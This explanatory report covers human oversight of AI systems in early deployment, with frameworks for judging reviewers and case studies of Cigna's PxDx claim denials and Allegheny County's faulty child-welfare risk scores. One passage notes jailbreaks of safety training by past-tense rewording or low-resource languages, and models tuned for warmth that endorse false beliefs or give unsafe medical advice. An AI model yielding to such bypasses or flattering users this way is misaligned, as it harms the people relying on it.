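# Meaningful human oversight during early deployment of AI systems

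## What human oversight is and how to tell whether it works

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to monitor the system while it is in use and intervene to prevent harm. Examples include a radiologist who checks a scan-reading program's findings and a benefits officer who confirms or overturns a decision that software proposed. Organizations usually assign such reviewers when a system first goes into real use, because testing beforehand cannot find every error. Some reviewers catch a large share of the errors that reach them. Others approve nearly everything with little checking, but their sign-offs still leave a record of review, so the two are hard for outsiders to tell apart.

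### Layers and levels of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce, to a sufficient degree, the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. An organization has to designate reviewers, train them and give them a place in its structure. The effectiveness of the oversight depends on how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, not on whether a procedure exists.

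The framework has two layers. The task layer consists of the job the AI system does or assists with, the system itself, its users and the rules they work under. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor the task layer, their tools and their working conditions. In one hospital example, the task is to find acute bleeding in head CT scans. An AI tool highlights suspect regions, and a radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan with its help. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer monitors the tool's performance over time. One person can fill two roles. For example, a radiologist who uses the tool and overrides a wrong finding is both user and reviewer.

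Oversight also happens at different levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-generated report. Systemic oversight examines many outputs together, often over days or weeks, and leads to changes in the system or how people use it. For example, a designer might notice that accuracy is declining and retrain the model. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer, for instance, might order retraining based on patient reports.

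A reviewer who checks one scan at a time can spot a missed bleed but cannot see a system-level problem, such as the tool missing bleeds more often on scans from one particular machine. Finding that kind of problem requires both someone who can see all the cases and a way for front-line reviewers to report what they find.

### Meaningful and effective

Laws and guidelines call for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight, often without saying whether the words differ. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes them in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that goes beyond a formality and improves the quality of decisions, by a person whose position allows them to monitor the system in substance. It defines effective oversight as involvement that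 has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm or making an outcome fairer.

"Meaningful" and "effective" oversight overlap, since both definitions mention better decisions. Roughly, "meaningful" describes the reviewer's position and "effective" describes the results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the words as synonyms. A single definition can cover both with little loss when judging a real deployment. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer's ability to detect errors and act on them changes outcomes. The opposite is rubber-stamp review, in which an organization records an approval step as a check but the reviewer rarely detects an error.

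### Why errors survive testing

Early deployment is the first period of real use, when people are still discovering the errors that a system makes outside testing. It lasts as long as new kinds of error keep turning up. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term "post-deployment" for the broader phase that begins with early deployment. In the report, that phase starts when a system enters at least partial working operation, so a limited pilot already counts.

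Developers test their systems before deployment, often at length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nonetheless describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results often fail to predict how a system behaves in the world. This is partly because real inputs differ from test inputs. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer using shortcuts that don't work on a patient's rambling message. The report cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. In another study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

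Other faults arise where the AI system connects to other software. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, complained that its work had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the products built around the model. The complaints had run for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and the underlying model had not changed. Willison (2026), in a blog entry also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes the company's account of one of the changes. Engineers had meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn instead, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive.

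Testing the model by itself could not have exposed this fault, because the model was fine, and testing the product did not expose it either. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the bug got past multiple human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of those. Something similar had happened the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that worsened Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Users began to report the problem in early August, but at first the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reproduces the passage in which Anthropic says that its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often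 recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Some errors are so rare that a test will probably miss them. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 outputs. The chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, with p = 0.0001, so a test of 1,000 outputs has only about a 10% chance of catching it. In a million outputs of real use, it would occur about 100 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in service process billions a day. They forecast rare failures by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful as a warning to developers, but they are weak grounds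 for doing without review.

When many people use a system, some will also try things that its test designers did not think of. Researchers have got around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and others did it by writing in a language that was scarce in the training data. Rao and colleagues add that AI outputs typically vary even when the input does not, so a system that passed a test once may fail it the next time.

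Besides stopping errors, reviewers in early deployment are among the first to learn how often the system errs, and in what ways. But they are not a substitute for a sound system. The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which in a number of cases recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers counted on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many of the oncologists lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it. Critics of human oversight go further and argue that it mainly serves to legitimize flawed systems, but Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators did find the errors of automated systems. They consider the evidence mixed, so the question is under what circumstances review works.

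### Four conditions for a reviewer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if the reviewer has causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know of the risk and the action), self-control (they are able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to). Without all four, a person can't reliably avert a risk.

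Causal power is the power to change the outcome. Reviewers lack it if their stop button does not work or if their office routinely ignores their objections. Sterz and colleagues call options like these "pseudo-options". The EDPS describes a similar case in Poland's job centers between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got, and advisers had formal authority to override it. But local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so advisers there could do little with that authority.

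Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to see that something is wrong and what to do about it. A judge who receives a risk score for a violent partner but has had no training in what the score measures cannot tell a wrong score from a right one. The EDPS reports complaints of this kind about a tool that courts and police use in the Basque Country. Reviewers also need time to apply what they know. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway, and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

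A reviewer with power and knowledge can still fail for lack of self-control, which covers the ability to choose an action, follow it through and stay attentive. Extreme tiredness destroys self-control, and the job itself can too. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Telling that person more sternly to pay attention would not help much, because the problem is the design of the job.

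A racist admissions officer who overrides an AI system whenever it ranks applicants of color highly plainly lacks fitting intentions. More ordinary failures of intention come from incentives. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff formally had to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS judges that these employees had, in theory, both the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, but lacked the motivation.

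Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Oversight is therefore effective when the overseer has this responsibility and fitting intentions. If a company gives its reviewer a button that does nothing or a score the reviewer can't interpret, it removes the grounds for blaming the reviewer when something goes wrong, even if the job description clearly assigns the blame.

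The conditions are better for diagnosing problems with oversight than for proving that it works. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because overseeing factory robots requires different things from overseeing university admissions. An auditor can turn the conditions into a checklist of items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the reviewer has had training. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such checklists with direct tests, in which reviewers monitor a system for a set time and investigators measure whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Direct tests cost much more than checklists, need people who know how to run experiments, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. But an organization can tick every item on a checklist while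 its reviewers catch no errors, so some measurement seems hard to avoid where errors would do serious harm.

### Counting the errors that remain

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats review as a signal detection problem, and what to measure follows from that approach. The reviewer has to pick out the bad outputs from a stream that is mostly correct. The catch rate is the share of erroneous outputs shown to reviewers that they detect. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but be useless. The approval rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers accept, and it is usually the easiest of the three to obtain because the software logs it automatically.

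Two well-known human tendencies lower the catch rate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Sterz and colleagues explain that this bias grows as systems get better, because it is rational to focus on other work when a system is nearly always right. After a long period without bad consequences, this becomes a habit. Vigilance decrement is the decline in detection the longer a person watches for rare events.

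The number of errors that get past review is

N × e × (1 − r × c × k)

where N is the number of outputs, e the share of them that are wrong, r the share that people review, c the catch rate, and k the share of catches that lead to a correction. The system makes N × e errors. Reviewers see a fraction r of these, detect a fraction c of what they see, and get a fraction k of what they detect put right. (If reviewers concentrate on the riskier outputs, r should be the share of the errors that they see, which may be well above the share of all outputs.)

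Because r, c and k are multiplied, a low value for one limits the result however high the others are. If reviewers see everything and catch 80% of the errors, but only half of their objections lead to a correction, they remove 40% of the errors. The four conditions affect these factors. Lack of knowledge or attention mostly lowers c, lack of power mostly lowers k, and bad incentives can lower both.

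Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 200 (2%) of them wrong. People review every output and never reject a correct one, and every error they catch gets corrected.

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 98.4% |
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 99.8% |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 100.0% |

Suppose 200 of an AI system's 10,000 decisions are wrong, and reviewers reject only wrong ones. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors miss 40 and approve 98.4% of all decisions, while those who catch 10% miss 180 and approve 99.8%. The approval rate differs by only two percentage points between perfect review and no review, so a manager looking at it on a dashboard would hardly notice the difference.

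False alarms make even that small difference in approval rates harder to interpret. With full review, the approval rate is 1 − e × c − (1 − e) × f, where f is the false alarm rate. A reviewer who catches only 10% of the errors but also rejects 1.4% of the correct outputs has an approval rate of 98.4%, the same as the good reviewer in the table. Someone who sends back 160 outputs at random would also have that approval rate, and would catch about three errors.

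Early in deployment, nobody yet knows the system's error rate, e, which makes approval rates harder to interpret. An approval rate of 99.8% could mean that reviewers catch 10% of the errors of a system that is wrong 2% of the time, or 80% of the errors of a system that is wrong 0.25% of the time. If the approval rate climbs over several months, the system may have improved, reviewers may have stopped checking, or both. The EDPS mentions VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time, which could mean that the system is good and officers use it carefully, or that they defer to whatever it recommends.

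Both explanations can be true at once, because reviewers have fewer errors to find when a system improves, and they may then catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the system in the table improved until only 1% of its outputs were wrong, and the reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 50% because they saw errors half as often. Fifty errors would remain, up from 40 before the improvement, but the approval rate would rise from 98.4% to 99.5%, which most people would interpret as a good sign.

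To measure a reviewer's catch rate, someone has to know which outputs were wrong without relying on the reviewer's decisions. Later events sometimes reveal an error, as when a patient returns with a bleed that both the software and the doctor missed, but this happens late and only for some cases. An organization can also plant known errors among the outputs, as airports do with X-ray images of bags. Or it can have a second person, with more time and no knowledge of the reviewer's verdict, recheck a random sample that includes approved outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about ten errors, which is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 10%, but not from one of 70%.

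## Doctors who signed insurance denials in about a second

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to pick out claims it could refuse to pay, and its doctors signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, they signed more than 300,000, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported this in March 2023, based on internal company documents and interviews with former employees.

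### From mismatch to signature

Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Normally a nurse screens the claim, and then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews it and decides. Former insurance executives said a denial handled this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna spent less by paying for them without review.

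Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who became Cigna's chief medical officer, helped to develop a cheaper way of refusing them. His team listed tests and procedures, together with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for each one. A claim then went through these steps:

1. The patient has the test, and the physician bills Cigna, giving a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. The software looks up the pair of codes. If they match an entry on the list, Cigna pays automatically.
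3. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for denial as "not medically necessary" and sends it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs a batch of these denials electronically.
5. Cigna sends the patient a letter with the medical director's signature. The patient can appeal, or the physician can resubmit the claim with another diagnosis code.

Former employees said the doctors did not see any patient records at the fourth step. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. One said, "We literally click and submit," and that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Muney himself said no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

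One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test. The medical director who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims that month. A director who opened van Terheyden's file could have read why his doctor had ordered the test.

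### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. That is less than a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months, and Cigna spread it over several doctors. The busiest rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which at the average pace would have taken about 40 hours. Two colleagues rejected more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, so these three people seem to have signed most of the total. (Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph of a complaint that repeats them.)

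A quick review can be adequate if the reviewer has time to take in the information on which the decision depends. A reviewer can see at a glance that an invoice has no date, but judging medical necessity requires knowing the patient's symptoms and history. In one second, a doctor could at most confirm that two codes did not match, which the software had already established. Even 1.2 seconds probably overstates the attention that any one patient got, because it is the time for a whole batch divided by the number of claims in it.

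A manager could also have ruled out real review from the monthly count, without timing the reviews. Even if the busiest doctor had done nothing but PxDx for all of those two months, or about 320 working hours, that would have allowed less than ten seconds per claim.

Real review would have been expensive. At five minutes per claim, 300,000 claims take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for nearly 80 full-time doctors. Muney said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, and that this would be inefficient. An internal presentation from 2014 shows Cigna considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the list. The company estimated that it would then deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a conventional review costs a few hundred dollars, the plan would have saved money only if the doctors did not do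 one.

### A lookup table, not a learned model

PxDx is a rule-based system. People wrote the list of acceptable pairs, and the software checks claims against it, whereas a learned model derives patterns from past data. Cigna (2023) stated in a press release that PxDx is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Calling it "not artificial intelligence" is fair, but the claim that it isn't an algorithm is hard to accept, since a fixed procedure that turns codes into decisions is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

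How the software reached its answer makes little difference to the doctor who signs. The doctor receives a proposed denial, has no separate information to check it against, and can clear the queue fastest by accepting everything. Replacing the list with a neural network would change none of this, though it would make the reasons for a denial harder to find.

The type of system affects which errors occur. If the list omits a legitimate diagnosis for a procedure, PxDx denies every claim with that pair of codes, perhaps thousands of them. Someone who studied the list, or compared denials across many patients, could find such a fault with far less work than doctors reading one file at a time. But studying the list would not reveal a patient whose situation the codes describe badly, so somebody has to open the file to find that kind of error.

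PxDx was more than a decade old when the story broke, but each addition to its list was like a new deployment. Before Cigna added the nerve test, it had been paying for the test "for all conditions without review". It therefore had no experience of refusing the test and could not have known how many of the 17,800 expected denials would be mistakes.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna responded to the story with a list of eight facts. It described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments to physicians for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. Cigna said the review takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. It said it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Physicians can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit, or appeal. According to Cigna, most patients pay nothing extra,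 because physicians in its network should not bill them for a refused service. It said Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, uses a similar process, but that Cigna, unlike Medicare, has medical directors review the mismatches and discuss them with physicians. Cigna also said that savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

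Much of this is compatible with the reporting, since a small percentage of claims can still affect many people. If the 300,000 denials in two months were the 6% of claims that Cigna does not pay automatically, PxDx was handling about five million claims in that time. The 94% figure doesn't show whether the other 6% should have been denied.

The argument about speed holds for claims that match the list, since automatic payment is fast. It does not explain why Cigna added the nerve test. Cigna was already paying every claim for that test without review, so adding it to the list could only slow payments down or stop them.

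Low cost is a better argument, since it is reasonable to spend less effort checking a $350 bill than a refusal of surgery. But the patient can still be billed, as van Terheyden was, and Cigna acknowledged a "potential for increased out of pocket costs" in its own presentation on the nerve test. In other cases, a physician in the network absorbs the loss from a wrong denial. Low stakes might justify an openly automatic denial that is easy to correct, but not a doctor's signature on a judgment the doctor has not made. The comparison with Medicare has the same weakness, because Medicare's automatic system, according to ProPublica, blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds.

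Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unless the physician resubmitted. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

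RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects to using his case as an example, although its author has little doubt that Cigna and every other insurer deny claims they should pay. But the doctor who signed the denial had no way of knowing whether it was correct.

It is unclear how many PxDx denials were wrong. A ProPublica follow-up quotes a letter to Cigna from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. According to the letter, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, appealed about one in five refusals to authorize a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures suggest that some PxDx denials may have been wrong too, but they cover decisions made before treatment, often about other kinds of care. People with strong cases are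 also probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong.

### What the doctors lacked, and what the logs could show

Knowledge was the most clearly missing of the four conditions for an effective reviewer. The doctors may well have had the power to take a claim out of a batch, but without the files they had no reason to choose one claim over another. Signing in batches also made self-control almost irrelevant, because the doctors never had to focus on an individual patient.

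Intentions are harder to judge. ProPublica says it never reported an incentive to deny claims, but it did report that medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Such a scorecard can discourage careful reading without rewarding denials, much as volume targets discouraged it among the staff who validated Robodebt notices.

Cigna's own records were enough to show that doctors didn't know the cases they were denying, since they included the number of denials each doctor signed and the time spent. It would also have helped to count how often doctors opened a patient's file before signing and how often they rejected a proposed denial, if the software kept that data. If doctors almost never did either, their signatures added nothing. A former official who helped conceive the program said that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal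 gray zone", but that the legal department approved it.

Although a very short time per case shows that no real review took place, a longer time does not show that one did, because a doctor can leave a file open while answering email. If Cigna had imposed a minimum of two minutes, some doctors might have just waited before signing. Averages can also hide a mix of careful and instant reviews, so it is worth looking at the whole distribution of times. Review times also don't measure how many denials were wrong. To find that out, Cigna would have needed doctors to read the files behind a random sample of denials.

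### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide on medical necessity, because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025 in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He held that the plan's wording does not allow software to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds per request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

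The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he took the patients' allegations as true. He ruled that three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, could not sue over PxDx because Cigna's uncontested evidence showed that it had denied their insurance claims in other ways. He also dismissed the direct claims for unpaid benefits, mainly because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The claims for breach of fiduciary duty and under California's unfair competition law survived, according to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025).

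By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed October 29, 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to file for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial date was November 30, 2027. A parallel suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

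The other prominent case concerns nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, describes a lawsuit over the tool in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

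The complaint alleges that 90% of the tool's denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did so. This is not the "90% error rate" that news stories and social media posts have reported, for the same reason as with Cigna's appeals. Internal documents from naviHealth are more telling. According to Potter, the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. These reviewers might have known a patient's case well and still had little power to depart from the prediction. Measuring time per case would not reveal that problem, but comparing predicted days with approved days would. If the difference is nearly always close to zero, human judgment is changing very little.

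The surviving claims against UnitedHealth also rest on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could amend its defense. Neither case had reached trial by then.

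### Rules about who decides

California already barred anyone but a competent licensed health professional from denying care as medically unnecessary. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The words "other software tool" mean that an insurer could not avoid the law by arguing that its system is not AI. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make these decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. It seems hard to consider all of these without opening the patient's file. But the law sets no minimum time per case, and state insurance law largely does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

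In January 2026, Medicare began a related pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for certain services, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. When Medicare's administrators announced the pilot in 2025, they specified that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request. They also planned to pay the companies a share of the spending the reviews prevent, which gives the companies a reason to prefer refusals.

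WISeR requires a licensed clinician to make the decision, but Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors too. Judging WISeR's human review would require knowing how long clinicians spend on each proposed refusal, whether they open the records, how often they overrule the software, and what a second clinician finds in a random sample of the refusals they approve.

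## Child welfare staff who overrode a faulty risk score

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible child neglect or abuse calls for an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For about two and a half years, a technical fault made many of the scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores they saw.

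### How a report gets its score

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes the screeners' work. A call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the written report. The screener hears the caller's account and can look up everyone involved in the county's records, which include earlier child welfare cases and criminal history. The software displays a score only after the screener has submitted the details. The screener then recommends opening an investigation, closing the report, or making a field check to see whether an investigation is needed.

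The original tool used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, with each point covering 5% of cases and 20 marking the riskiest 5%. The screener saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the report. In an example from the tool's designers (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*), one child scores 12 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees a 15.

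If any child's removal score reached 18, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, staff could still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

### Zeros in place of family histories

When the tool looked up a family in the county's databases, some queries returned 0 where they should have returned a count or a "yes". A family with several earlier reports could therefore appear to have none. This usually made the score too low, though some scores were too high.

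*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up to the earlier paper of the same title, tabulates 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and right in 22%. Some of the mismatches had causes other than the scoring fault, such as a later change in who was suspected of the abuse. Most of the errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points. But even a small error near a threshold can change whether a report is flagged. Of the 2,849 reports that should have been flagged, 1,958 were not, and another 41 were flagged by mistake.

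Fogliato and colleagues say the county discovered the fault "some time after the tool was deployed", but give no date. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 1, 2019, thirty months after launch and about two months after the county replaced the first version of the tool. The researchers praise the county for disclosing the problem because they think such faults are common but rarely disclosed.

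The county fixed another early fault much faster, by December 2016. In the first months, the tool could not score a report if the databases held nothing on the children. Anyone can see that a score is missing, but no one can tell from the score alone that a 12 should have been a 16.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

The fault created a natural experiment. Researchers could not ethically show false risk scores to people making decisions about real children, but the fault had done so, and the correct scores could be calculated afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare reports that had the same displayed score but different correct scores. If staff had simply followed the display, they would have investigated these reports equally often, whatever their correct scores.

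The data run from January 2015 to December 2017. The researchers excluded reports without a score and those where staff had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate. That left 11,802 reports.

| Reports after launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
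| Flag displayed | 66% |
| Flag displayed by mistake | 57% |
| Flag due, whether displayed or not | 71% |

Among reports that should have been flagged, staff investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Their extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

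Staff could have produced this pattern without recognizing that any score was wrong. The correct score summarizes a family's records, so a screener who ignored the tool and judged each family by those records would produce much the same pattern. Staff did pay attention to the tool, though. Of the reports that would have earned a flag, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% afterwards, while their overall rate stayed at about 45%. Cheng and Chouldechova estimate that, for otherwise similar reports, each additional point in the displayed score was associated with an increase of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance of an investigation. A score of 20 instead of 1 would therefore add about 15 percentage points. Staff seem to have treated the score as one modest piece of evidence among several, which limited the harm that a wrong score could do.

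The errors were not random, which weakens the experiment. Only families with a history could have a false zero, so the underestimated reports may have been more worrying in ways that even the correct score missed. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from features of the case. After they adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, staff were still more likely to investigate underestimated reports, and these investigations more often led to services. This supports the conclusion that staff did not follow the score blindly, but it can't show exactly how much of the difference came from correcting errors.

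A "correct" score is also only one that was calculated correctly. It predicts what the authorities will do, and nobody knows for certain which children came to harm after staff closed a report. Whether a family was offered services is a better check, but this is known only for investigated reports, and the caseworkers who make the offer can presumably read the same family records. The study therefore doesn't give the rate at which staff caught faulty scores.

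Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated mistaken flags less often than flags in general. But when Fogliato and colleagues compared the mistaken flags with similar reports that had no flag, staff seemed to investigate the flagged ones more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This would fit a slight automation bias, but the evidence is weak because there were only 41 such reports. Scores that are too high may be harder to notice because they conflict only with the absence of anything alarming in the file, while a score that is too low conflicts with something specific, such as three earlier reports. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may also prefer an unnecessary investigation to a missed child.

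### Why staff could resist

Child welfare staff were able to override faulty scores, although experts in several randomized trials failed to resist wrong AI advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain the overrides mainly by the staff's access to other evidence. Screeners had spoken to the caller, and the county's records still showed a family's history correctly when the tool had read it as zero. Screeners also had time to check this evidence, unlike Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in seconds without seeing a file. The score came last, so many screeners had probably formed a view before they saw it.

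Staff also had the authority to act on that view. The score was only advisory for most reports. Closing a flagged report required a supervisor's approval, but supervisors evidently gave it often, since about a third of flagged reports were not investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also suspected that experience helped, because many of the screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners who had worked there before the launch, 16 junior ones who started after it, and 49 others, mostly temporary staff. The junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely, at 1.1 percentage points per point of score instead of 0.8. But all three groups compensated about equally well for scores that were too low. For reports without a flag, each group was 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate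 when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct.

So experience from before the tool was introduced seems to matter less than access to the records. But the newcomers worked alongside senior colleagues and may have picked up their habits. A single agency can't show what would happen in an office where everyone had learned the job using the score.

### From wrong cases to a broken system

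For thirty months, staff made many sound decisions despite wrong scores, but doing so did not lead them to the fault. Each screener could correct single cases without seeing that many disagreements had the same cause. A screener who saw a score of 12 for a family with a long history could reasonably think that the model weighted the factors differently. The tool displayed none of its inputs, so screeners could not see the false zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but that staff might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The staff's good judgment may have helped to hide the problem by preventing some of the bad outcomes that would have prompted an inquiry.

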